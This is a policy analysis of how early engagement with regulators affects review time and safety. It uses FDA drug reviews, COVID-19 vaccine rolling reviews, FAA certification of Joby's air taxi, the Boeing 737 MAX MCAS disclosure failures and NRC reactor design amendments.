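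Companies also delayed spending to avoid wasting money on drugs that failed in human trials. They put off investing in factories until they were sure they would apply, and started expensive studies of cancer risk in animals as late as possible. A regulator that wants these sections sooner is therefore asking companies to spend more on drugs that may never reach the market.

### Pilot 2: fixed dates or triggering events

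Pilot 2 covered the years between the end of phase 1 and the application. The FDA and the company agreed in advance how often to exchange scientific advice. Seven of the nine products had a fixed schedule of meetings. The other two used what the evaluators called the trigger method, in which an event in the drug's development, such as a finished study, prompted a request for a meeting.

The fixed schedules slipped because drug development rarely goes to plan. Negotiating each schedule took more than 20 hours of a project manager's time and 20 of reviewers' time, and staff then had to keep rescheduling. They had also committed to meetings before anyone knew what the meetings would need to cover. The evaluators estimated that a product on a fixed schedule would take 512 more staff hours than an ordinary Fast Track product, with nearly three-quarters of those extra hours going to in-person meetings.

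Staff and companies both preferred the trigger method. The FDA could refuse unnecessary meetings, and companies still knew how soon their questions would be answered. But only one of the nine products had reached the application stage by the time of the evaluation, so it was too early to tell whether either method led to better applications or faster approval. Developers and reviewers of AI models face the same choice of method when they decide when to test checkpoints.

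### The months between the last trial and the application

Early submission could save the most time after the last trial ends, when the company has its results but has not yet applied. *Is FDA Too Slow?* (Mezher, 2017) summarises a study of this gap by Thomas Marciniak, a retired FDA team leader, and Victor Serebruany of Johns Hopkins University. For the 15 new heart and kidney drugs that the FDA reviewed between 2011 and 2015, companies took a median of eight months to apply and an average of 12. The FDA then took ten months on average, seven for the scientific review and three for managers to decide.

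The companies' times also varied much more than the FDA's. The makers of the blood thinners Eliquis and Xarelto each applied four months after their main trials ended, while the maker of the heart drug Corlanor took 51 months. The paper concluded that there was little room to speed up the FDA's part.

The company needs some of this time to analyse the results and write its report. But the FDA's reviewers usually have nothing to do on the drug in the meantime, when they could be reading the manufacturing section, the animal studies or even the trial data.

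In 2018 the FDA's cancer centre started Real-Time Oncology Review, which lets reviewers begin their analysis before the company finishes its application. The company sends the key results and data sets once the data from the main trial are final. In July 2018 the FDA approved a wider use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali less than a month after receiving the complete application and several months before its deadline. In May 2019 Piqray, another breast cancer drug, became the first entirely new medicine approved through the scheme, about three months ahead of the deadline.

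Comparing these times with the usual six or ten months overstates the scheme's effect. The FDA initially chose drugs that promised a substantial improvement and had simple trial designs and easily interpreted results. Its cancer reviewers would probably have handled such drugs quickly anyway. The 2006 evaluation found that they already tried to finish every high-priority application within six months, whatever its official status. The FDA could learn more by comparing qualifying applications that used the scheme with qualifying applications that did not. It should measure the time from the end of the trial, because a company could otherwise make the review look shorter by delaying the last part of its application.

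The Split Real Time Application Review pilot extends the idea beyond cancer, to new uses of medicines that the FDA has already approved. The company sends its application in two parts about two months apart. The first contains most of the application, including the headline trial results, and the second adds the final trial reports and clinical summaries. Neither scheme changes the FDA's official deadlines. Because reviewers can start early, the split can shorten the time from complete application to decision by about two months at most, but it cannot speed up the trial.

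### COVID-19 vaccines

The best-known rolling reviews are those of the COVID-19 vaccines. The EMA began reviewing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 6 October 2020, starting with laboratory studies and early results from human trials. The companies announced their final efficacy results on 18 November and applied for EU authorisation at the end of the month. The EMA recommended the vaccine on 21 December. The formal review took three weeks, compared with a normal limit of 210 days, which excludes pauses while the company answers questions. The whole process took 11 weeks from the start of the rolling review.

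The British regulator also began its rolling review in October and authorised the vaccine on 2 December, two weeks after the final results. In the United States, the FDA authorised emergency use on 11 December, three weeks after Pfizer's request. The FDA had told manufacturers that it wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants, so Pfizer could not have made its request much sooner, even if staff had reviewed the other data faster. For the full US licence, Pfizer completed a rolling application in May 2021, and the FDA approved it that August, about five months before the agency's deadline.

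These reviews have no proper comparison group. Regulators put the vaccines ahead of other work, and the trials produced results quickly because infections were so common. Rolling review clearly helped the agencies decide within weeks, but nobody knows how much longer they would have taken if they had given the vaccines the same priority and received everything at once.

Early review can be wasted, as it was with CureVac's vaccine. The EMA began its rolling review in February 2021, before the main trial had produced results. The vaccine's efficacy in that trial was only 48 per cent, and CureVac withdrew it from review that October. The risk of wasted work was reasonable during a pandemic, because delaying a good vaccine by several weeks would have done far more harm. It is harder to justify for an ordinary medicine.

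The most prominent safety problem appeared after authorisation. In April 2021 the EMA concluded that unusual blood clots were a very rare side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which had also gone through rolling review. The trials were too small to reveal such a rare harm reliably, so reviewing the same data more slowly would probably not have revealed it.

### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a much more ambitious scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. It covers medicines that serve one of five national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis, making drugs in the United States or lowering their cost. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that it was meant to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two months.

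Companies have to send the manufacturing section and proposed label at least 60 days before the final part of the application, according to FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. The FDA then checks that the application is complete, which it planned to do in 14 to 21 days instead of the usual 60, before the target review period of one to two months. Together, these stages take about three and a half to four and a half months, which would still be fast but is more than twice the advertised time.

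By early May 2026 the FDA had approved seven products under the programme, 42 to 61 days after filing by its own count. It counted 50 days for Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, Foundayo, which it approved on 1 April. But Reuters had listed the pill among drugs whose approval process was under way on 15 January, 76 days before the approval, so the official count leaves out some of the time staff spent on it.

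Five of the seven approvals involved medicines that the FDA had already approved in some form, including an old antibiotic and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. FDA staff had also recommended some early candidates because they could review them quickly, according to the Associated Press (2026). These products would probably have needed less review than an average new medicine even without a voucher.

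The programme's main failure so far is bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. The FDA delayed its decision by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the drug's potential for abuse, then rejected it in February 2026. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* explains that the drug had met its main goal in a well-run trial. That goal was a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure meant to stand in for benefits patients would notice, and the FDA did not accept it.

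The rejection took about four months and rested on information the agency already had when it awarded the voucher, according to BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers*. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets said the FDA had agreed to the data Disc planned to submit and then apparently changed its mind. Disc later reached an agreement to reapply with a phase 3 trial, and BioSpace reported that a decision could come in mid-2027.

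Reuters also found that FDA staff had delayed a decision on wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month while they looked into reports of a seizure and a blood clot, and a death they considered related to treatment. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, found it reassuring that the agency was willing to wait. The FDA had allowed for such delays from the start. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Begins Pilot for Speeding Drug Reviews* notes that the agency could extend a review if the application was incomplete or the main trial results were ambiguous.

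Other evidence suggests that the deadlines put pressure on the checks. Lilly wanted the FDA to finish its completeness check for the weight-loss pill in one week, and they settled on two. A person involved told the Associated Press that important chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official had told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Submitting the manufacturing section early should prevent such gaps in the data.

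The Associated Press also reported that senior leaders voted on approvals under the programme while the staff reviewers had no vote. The FDA says in its fact sheet that the relevant centre still makes the decision through its normal process. Even if that is formally correct, a reviewer may find it hard to delay a drug that the agency's leaders have publicly promised to decide on within weeks.

Several former officials thought the target itself was wrong. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Richard Pazdur, who led the cancer centre when it introduced Real-Time Oncology Review, told Bloomberg Law that different applications need different amounts of time. His objection deserves some weight because he had spent years trying to speed up reviews.

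Makary left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this. By then, according to McGovern, the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, five of them after Makary left. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) says that the agency had approved none since he left, but McGovern names two, the cholesterol pill enlicitide and the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib. The programme's council of senior officials had reviewed neither. Daraxonrasib took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs do under the existing rules.

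McGovern also cites Reuters' finding that the programme brought several approvals forward by eight months or more. Early submission can explain only part of that, because the FDA also shortened the completeness check, gave these products priority and involved its leaders directly. It did this while its drug centre was losing a fifth of its staff, so applications without vouchers may have waited longer. If they did, some of the time saved on these products was added to other patients' wait.

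### Which parts can reviewers read early?

Animal studies, results from completed trials and much of the manufacturing section are best suited to early review because they are mostly finished before the last trial ends, and the trial's results seldom change them. Reviewing them early saves time if they contain a problem that the company can fix in a few months.

The deciding data, however, come from the last large trial, and neither the company nor the FDA can normally look at them before it ends. Trials usually keep doctors and patients from knowing who received the drug, and the company from seeing how the groups compare, because knowing could affect how they run the trial or report its results. An independent committee may examine interim results for safety, but it keeps them confidential. Even complete results can be hard to judge without the other sections, because a side effect that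 is acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer may not be in one for high cholesterol.

However, reviewers can start on the results as soon as the trial's data are final. If a company that would normally take eight months to apply sent its data after one month, reviewers would have seven months to work on the data before the application arrived. That is as long as the average scientific review of the heart and kidney drugs. The time saved would be shorter in practice, because staff would need to be free at the right time and would have to work without the company's finished analysis.

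The FDA can also decide early how it will judge the results. Before running their trial, bitopertin's makers needed a firm answer on whether the FDA would accept the surrogate endpoint, much more than they needed a faster review of its results.

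## Agreeing the certification rules for a new aircraft early

Aircraft developers need early answers from their regulator, as bitopertin's makers did from the FDA. Before they build expensive test aircraft, they want to know which rules a design must meet and which tests will show that it does. Most of the rules for an ordinary small aeroplane already exist. But an electric air taxi takes off like a helicopter and cruises on wings, so the company and the FAA have to work out which existing rules fit and write new ones for the rest.

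### What the two sides settle before and after filing

A company that often deals with the FAA can begin with a Partnership for Safety Plan, a signed agreement that covers all its projects. It sets out how the two sides will communicate, which managers will settle disputes that engineers cannot, and how much checking the FAA will delegate. AIA, AEA, GAMA and the FAA expect every company that regularly certifies products to have one, preferably before starting a particular project. They accept that the plan may be of little benefit to one-time applicants, and many air taxi start-ups are one-time applicants.

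Agreements about a particular aircraft come in a rough order:

| Step | What it settles | When |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation meetings | What is new about the design and which issues are critical | Before the application |
| Preliminary certification basis | A first list of the rules that apply | Before the application |
| Certification plan | The design, the schedule and how the company will comply with each rule | In draft around the time of the application, complete before the main compliance work |
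| Certification basis | The rules that the design must meet | After the application |
| Special conditions | Extra rules for unusual features that the existing rules do not cover | After the application |
| Means of compliance | The test, analysis or inspection that will show that the design meets a rule | After the application |
| Issue papers | The positions of the FAA and the company on new or disputed questions | After the application |

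Most of these steps come after the application, whereas a reactor developer would do much of the comparable work before filing. An aircraft's formal review can therefore include years of discussion that the NRC would count as pre-application engagement.

The means of compliance has mattered more since December 2016, when the FAA replaced its detailed design requirements for small aeroplanes with rules that state only the required result. GAO explains that each applicant now has to show how its design achieves that result. A company may therefore know every rule that applies to its aircraft but not which tests it will have to run.

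None of these agreements guarantees approval. Under the FAA's *Enhanced Project Specific Certification Plan (ePSCP) Guide* (2021), the agency commits staff to a project once it agrees to the certification plan, but the plan is not "a binding contract" to approve the design. FAA regulations, orders and policies take precedence over the plan, so a change of policy can override its agreed terms.

The law offers somewhat firmer protection, because the FAA normally judges a design against the regulations in force when the company applied. For an air taxi, this protection lasts only three years. A company that needs longer has to ask for an extension and update the regulations in its certification basis. Applying early gets the detailed discussions started sooner, but the three years also run out sooner.

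### Joby's two certification bases

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, is developing an air taxi for a pilot and four passengers, with six electric propellers that tilt upwards for take-off. It applied for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, on 2 November 2018, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024). In February 2021 Joby announced that it had agreed a certification basis with the agency, made up of the rules for small aeroplanes plus special conditions for the aircraft's unusual features.

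Joby seemed to have settled the most important question early, which was how its aircraft would be classified, but FAA staff still disagreed about it. In 1997 the agency had defined a category called powered-lift, for aircraft that take off on engine power and cruise on wings, but it never wrote design standards for it. According to *DOT*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING about a 2023 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), some staff thought air taxis belonged in this category. Others preferred to certify them as aeroplanes, for which standards existed, and management agreed. In 2021 managers abandoned work that would have let powered-lift aircraft carry paying passengers, and tried to abolish the category.

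In a staff survey that year, some employees complained of personal bias in these decisions, and some were afraid to raise problems. In spring 2022, after a few changes among senior officials, the FAA reversed its position and chose the powered-lift category. The Air Current, an aviation news service, dates the decision to April, and FLYING dates the announcement to May. DOT OIG's *Regulatory Gaps and Lack of Consensus Hindered FAA's Progress* concluded that the change "caught industry by surprise". According to Smart Cities Dive, developers had expected the aeroplane category because of what FAA executives had told them.

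Tara Neider of TerraPower worried that helpful people in a meeting might not speak for their colleagues back in the office. The FAA executives who spoke to developers were in charge, but their policy did not last once the agency's leadership changed.

The FAA had an office for early work on novel aircraft, the Center for Emerging Concepts and Innovation, founded in 2020, but the auditors found that several FAA staff and managers were unsure what it was responsible for. In April 2023 the agency put early engagement and later certification work under one branch manager, partly to make the handover between teams smoother. That should help with handovers, but it would not have resolved a dispute over policy.

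After the reversal, the FAA had to issue new certification bases to Joby, its Californian rival Archer Aviation and the German company Lilium. It could now select from its rules for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and write new ones where nothing fitted, instead of adding to the small-aeroplane rules. It published proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft in November 2022 and final ones in March 2024, nearly two years after the reversal and more than five years after Joby applied. The FAA had not accepted any industry standards for powered-lift aircraft, so it used issue papers to settle the means of compliance. Much of this was done before the criteria were final. When Joby announced in February 2024 that it had completed the third of five certification stages, the FAA had accepted the company's certification plans and most of its means of compliance.

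The new category also made it hard to qualify pilots. The existing rules required them to have experience in civilian powered-lift aircraft, but the FAA had never certified one. Powered-lift aircraft also could not carry passengers commercially. In 2023 Joby's chief executive, JoeBen Bevirt, asked Congress for an interim policy in case the FAA missed its December 2024 deadline for new pilot and operating rules. The agency issued the rules in October 2024.

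### Did the reversal delay Joby?

Applicants told the auditors they worried about meeting their certification dates, and some feared that a delay in the United States would disrupt launches in other countries. The FAA replied that its internal discussions "did not adversely affect the applicants' programs". Neither side published an estimate of the months or engineering hours lost.

The direct delay was probably shorter than the nearly two years between the reversal and the final criteria. Those criteria reuse many of the rules for small aeroplanes, so Joby should have been able to keep much of its earlier work, and it continued developing the aircraft in the meantime. Its application had also passed the three-year limit in November 2021, so the certification basis needed updating anyway. The FAA gives this as the reason the new basis dates from 14 June 2022.

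Joby's progress since then also suggests that the reversal was not its only problem. Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) announced that the company had switched on the first of several aircraft for the final stage of certification and expected flight tests in 2026. Its *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026) claimed a record 18-point increase in the FAA's progress on the fourth stage of the process. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that the company still had "a finite amount of work" to do before flight tests that count towards certification.

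By November, Joby had moved its first US passenger flights to 2027. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reports that Joby expects to train FAA pilots and do more of its own flight tests in the first half of that year. FAA pilots will begin their certification flights only after that, and Joby has not announced a date for the certificate. Most of this work is testing that Joby would have had to do under either set of rules, but having to agree the rules twice may have delayed its start.

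Archer has more flight testing left to do. In November 2026 it announced that the FAA had authorised piloted demonstration flights of its Midnight aircraft from ordinary runways. No pilot had yet taken Midnight from vertical flight to flight on its wings, which the company hoped to do by the end of the year. The choice of category cannot explain why that test had not yet happened.

AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that no electric air taxi has an FAA type certificate. Designs closer to helicopters also lack one, even though they avoided the reversal because the FAA had always planned to certify them as a special class. The comparison is only suggestive, since a developer can also fall behind for lack of money or customers.

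An FAA pilot programme is letting companies fly real missions before their aircraft are certified, and the agency will use the experience to write rules. Beta Technologies, for example, has used its electric aeroplanes to carry a pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. These flights may show the agency how the aircraft perform in ordinary use, but they do not let companies avoid certification. Joby's policy chief, Greg Bowles, said that commercial flights under the programme would depend on substantial flight testing by the FAA.

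Joby's formal review has now lasted more than eight years. In a late 2025 statement carried by the investor site TipRanks, the company said it had worked with the FAA for more than a decade on its certification basis, means of compliance and plans. X-energy took less time than that from first contact to its construction permit, and its formal review took only 18 months. We can't tell from these figures which regulator is faster, because Joby applied while much of its design and its rules were unsettled, and X-energy applied after years of preparation. Joby also needs approval of a finished design, whereas X-energy needed only permission to build.

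### Claims of time savings

The FAA and the manufacturers present early planning as a way to save time. The FAA planning guide lists shorter reviews and fewer revisions among the "potential benefits" of a good certification plan. AIA, AEA, GAMA and the FAA call the benefits of Partnership for Safety Plans "proven", but give no figures. The FAA's *Comprehensive Strategic Plan* also includes early engagement among its initiatives.

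In 2024 the U.S. Congress ordered an independent study of how the FAA should certify designs in future. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, produced the study, *Independent Study on the Future State of Type Certification Processes*, in November 2025, according to *Certification Publications* by GAMA, the general aviation manufacturers' association. GAMA says the study covers digital tools, a risk-based certification model, quicker corrective action, greater efficiency and lessons from other authorities. GAMA's description does not mention a comparison of projects with and without early engagement.

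No known study isolates the effect of early engagement on certification time. Aviation has no equivalent of Booz Allen's comparison of medicines with and without an FDA meeting, and researchers cannot make one for air taxis until regulators have decided on more of them.

The reversal offers a way to measure how much early work survives a change of rules. Joby and the FAA could list the compliance tasks they had agreed by spring 2022 and count how many they later kept, altered or discarded, along with the staff hours involved. This would give an estimate of d in the earlier model, the share of early work that has to be repeated. If d were low, agreeing technical details early would be worthwhile even for a company that expects the policy to change.

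### How firm should an early agreement be?

Manufacturers complain that the FAA can change requirements midway and that issue papers can take years to resolve, according to Gulf News' *eVTOL aircraft, aka air taxis, face delays in the US*. A start-up has to keep paying its engineers while it waits, and may run out of money. If the rules then change, some of its spending on tests and parts may be wasted. Developers therefore want the FAA to make decisions early and keep to them.

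A bipartisan bill would meet some of these demands. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, explain that it would direct the FAA to publish a plan to improve issue papers and to rely on industry-developed standards, so that a company could use a known method instead of negotiating its own. Aerospace America's *Certifying the Future* similarly argues that the FAA should turn recurring questions into guidance for later applicants. A few people GAO interviewed feared that the current approach would take too long if manufacturers brought many different designs.

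Draft recommendations from the FAA (2023) included reducing the workload from issue papers and asking companies to engage early on new technology. Faster issue papers and common standards would reduce the number of separate negotiations, but neither would prevent the FAA from changing how it classifies an aircraft.

The development of Joby's criteria also shows why the FAA might want to remain free to revise an agreement. The agency received comments on its 2022 proposal from 46 organisations and individuals, including foreign regulators, a pilots' union and several of Joby's competitors. The proposal had taken the term "loss of thrust" from older standards, which assumed that an engine would fail completely. On Joby's aircraft, a control system coordinates six propellers, so a fault could also produce too much thrust or leave a propeller pointing the wrong way. The FAA added a definition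 of "critical change of thrust" that covers both the amount and the direction.

It also strengthened the requirement for a controlled emergency landing, the equivalent of a glide in an aeroplane. The aircraft must now be able to make one whenever it lacks the power to continue flying safely, whatever the cause. A binding promise to keep the earlier wording might have saved Joby some work, but it would have left its passengers less protected. The 737 MAX crashes show how much can depend on a regulator's freedom to reconsider.

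The FAA did not accept every demand for stricter rules. Several foreign regulators, Airbus and the pilots' union wanted a higher safety target, under which an aircraft could still reach its destination or an alternative landing site after all but extremely improbable failures. The FAA made this level of approval optional, so Joby can still qualify at the lower level, with different limits on how it operates the aircraft.

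The FDA's special protocol assessment suggests a compromise, since only a new public health concern can reopen the agreement. If the FAA made a similar promise about certification rules, it could still correct a gap like the one in "loss of thrust", but changing an aircraft's category would be harder to justify. When the FAA made such a change, it cited the need for a "viable operational strategy", not a newly discovered hazard.

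Even that promise might not have saved Joby's first agreement, because the powered-lift definition had been in the regulations since 1997 and the FAA cannot simply promise one company that a regulation will not apply to it. A developer in Joby's position would have needed the agency to decide the category for all such aircraft, preferably by regulation, before negotiating the details of its own.

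Beta is less exposed to this problem because its first certificate does not depend on how the FAA classifies air taxis. It is certifying the CX300, an electric aeroplane that uses a runway, before a version that adds four propellers for vertical flight.

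## When the design changes after the regulator has looked

The FAA changed the rules that applied to Joby's aircraft while the aircraft itself stayed much the same. Boeing changed the design of the 737 MAX under unchanged rules, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### What Boeing first told the FAA

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. In January 2012, Boeing applied to add it to the existing certificate, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020). FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the new engines were larger and sat in a different place, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When the nose rose too high, MCAS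 moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

The original version worked only at high speeds and needed both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a strong G-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

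According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other differences. It presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. The FAA therefore did not examine MCAS in detail.

The House committee found that Boeing had chosen this description carefully. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to call MCAS an addition to speed trim when talking to outsiders. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan. Boeing also wanted to let pilots of earlier 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

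Boeing replied that it had never hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly mentioned it to regulators by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that some of Boeing's information described it as new. Their dispute is therefore mostly about emphasis, which matters when a regulator is deciding what to examine.

Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on a US Air Force tanker. The tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX version was different enough that Boeing should have presented it as novel. The FAA would then probably have required an issue paper, which might have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The MAX project produced 88 issue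 papers, none about MCAS.

### The redesign and the missing updates

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly at low speeds when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to these speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also dropped the G-force condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a strong G-force. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS.

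The following dates come from the House committee's investigation.

| Date | Boeing | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Does not learn of the result |
| April 2015 | | Decides to approve the stabiliser safety analysis itself |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | On the same day, an official who does not know of the change agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
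| November and December 2016 | Submits a revised stabiliser safety analysis | Accepts it and delegates approval to Boeing |
| January 2017 | Submits a revised autopilot safety analysis | Asks for corrections and delegates approval to Boeing |
| 8 March 2017 | | Certifies the 737 MAX |

The inspector general found that FAA flight-test personnel knew about the redesign, but that Boeing had not submitted documents describing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Courthouse News quotes the inspector general's finding that certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training were "unaware of the revision". Boeing said it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that agency personnel had seen the new version during test flights. Both accounts can be true, because different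 staff had judged the design's safety on paper.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover low-speed operation. According to the Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), Boeing assessed the danger of one false activation but not of repeated ones. Boeing had also rated a false activation as not dangerous enough to require a second sensor, a rating that depended heavily on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing recorded internally that a typical reaction took about four seconds and that one of more than ten could be catastrophic. It repeated this warning in six later updates, but no rule specifically required it to tell the FAA.

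Boeing's engineers had asked about both of the faults that mattered most. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 wrong sensor data set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Both crews also faced persistent stall warnings and conflicting speed readings. On the Ethiopian flight the engines stayed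 at take-off power, and the resulting high speed made the aircraft harder to control.

Design drift was only part of the problem, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots were doubtful even for the weaker version. But the redesign made those assumptions far more dangerous and relied far more heavily on the same sensor.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, even though the agency and Boeing had followed the established process. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA had found gaps in what Boeing told it but no "noncompliances", according to the House committee. The department had accepted before the OIG's report that poor communication "hampered" certification, The National reported.

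In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

### A duty to disclose, with the rule still unfinished

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 directs the FAA to require developers of airliners and other large aeroplanes to disclose five kinds of safety-critical information:

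- systems that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew;
- how the autopilot and automatic throttle work and fail;
- failures that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- handling problems that the company needs software to correct;
- safety assessments of these systems and of others whose failure could be hazardous.

Nearly every item would have covered some part of MCAS. The company must send the information directly to the FAA, even if the agency has delegated the approval. It must also disclose any later change that would "materially alter" what it submitted. At several milestones during certification, the FAA must check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

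The FAA has published its interim policy in a series of notices since November 2023. It finalized the latest, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, in March 2026. The notice builds on the certification plan and recommends using milestones as "gates" at which the FAA and the applicant examine the effects of changes. A change is material if it could affect a finding of compliance, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about how much to delegate. Applicants need not report speculative ideas, but should report a change once they are more likely than not to adopt it.

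By that standard, Boeing should have reported the MCAS redesign no later than 30 March 2016, when its managers approved it. The FAA would then have known about it months before handing the two safety analyses back to Boeing. But the notice has no legal force of its own.

The FAA proposed a binding regulation in January 2024. According to the Federal Register, companies would have to submit the safety-critical information within a year of applying or six months before their requested certification date, whichever came first. Boeing's deadline for the MAX would have been January 2013, two months after the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator. Boeing might still have left the result out, because the law relies on the company's judgement of which failures would be hazardous, and Boeing expected pilots to react faster.

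The FAA expected the regulation to cost little, since companies already provide much of this information. Yet the March 2026 notice describes the rulemaking as under way, and FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated in mid-September, lists no final version. Nearly six years after Congress passed the law, companies apparently still work under interim advice.

### The 777X: refusing to test an unfinished design

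A regulator can also limit design drift by declining to examine a design too early. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing's 777X, a large new airliner, advance to the stage at which FAA pilots take part in certification flights, according to an agency letter the Seattle Times reported that June. The FAA did not think the design was mature enough. It lacked data on a central avionics system, and Boeing was planning late changes to the flight controls. The FAA also wanted to see how Boeing would fix the cause of an incident during a December 2020 test flight, when the aircraft's nose moved without a command from the pilots.

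Boeing did not begin certification flights with the FAA until July 2024. The refusal cannot have caused all of that delay, because Boeing still had to finish the work on the FAA's list. If the FAA had allowed the flights in 2021, it might have had to repeat many of them after the flight controls changed. In terms of the earlier model, the FAA expected d to be high and decided not to start.

The FAA had already been discussing the aircraft with Boeing for years, but it refused to collect evidence about the aircraft's behaviour while Boeing was still changing that behaviour. NRC staff similarly turn down topical reports on unfinished work but will still discuss the ideas at a meeting.

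### The AP1000: an amendment that took longer than the original review

Reactor developers have also changed designs after approval, but mostly publicly. The NRC certified the Westinghouse AP1000 by regulation in January 2006. Certification settles the safety of a standard design, so companies can cite the certification when they apply to build a reactor of that design. Westinghouse applied to amend the certified design in May 2007, before anyone had started to build an AP1000 in the United States.

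The most contentious change was to the shield building, the thick outer structure that protects the reactor's steel containment vessel. Westinghouse wanted to replace much of the reinforced concrete with concrete sandwiched between steel plates. In October 2009 NRC staff told the company it had not shown that the new structure would withstand loads such as earthquakes. Westinghouse revised the design and did more tests. One NRC structural engineer still objected that part of the wall was too brittle, but the agency approved the design. The amendment also covered a new requirement to consider the impact of a large airliner, a wider range of ground conditions, and details of the control systems that the first certification had left for later.

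The NRC kept the 2006 findings that the changes did not affect, and its staff wrote their new safety evaluation as a supplement to the old one. The agency still took about four and a half years to approve the amendment, longer than the 46 months of the initial review. Reusing findings must have saved some work, but the new structure was difficult to judge, and Westinghouse revised its design document three more times during the review.

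The certification regulation also controls later changes by dividing the design information into tiers. A company needs NRC approval to depart from the most important information. It can change much of the rest on its own, unless the change fails one of several tests, for example by causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The builders of two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia needed well over 100 licence amendments during construction. The NRC set up a procedure that sometimes let them keep building a changed part at their own risk while its staff considered an amendment request.

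Both certification reviews of the AP1000 missed an error. After some accidents, the reactor relies on steam condensing on the inside of the containment vessel and running back into a tank of cooling water. Westinghouse later found that less water would return than its certified analysis had assumed. The design needed extra channels to collect the water, and NRC staff reviewed the correction when a company applied to build AP1000s in Florida.

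### NuScale: the same module with more power

NRC staff accepted the certification application for NuScale's small water-cooled reactor in March 2017 and finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, about 41 months later. The design had 12 modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity. Three months after the evaluation, NuScale announced that each module could produce 77 megawatts. The NRC did not complete the certification regulation for the 50-megawatt version until January 2023. That same month, NuScale applied for approval of the US460, a plant with six of the 77-megawatt modules.

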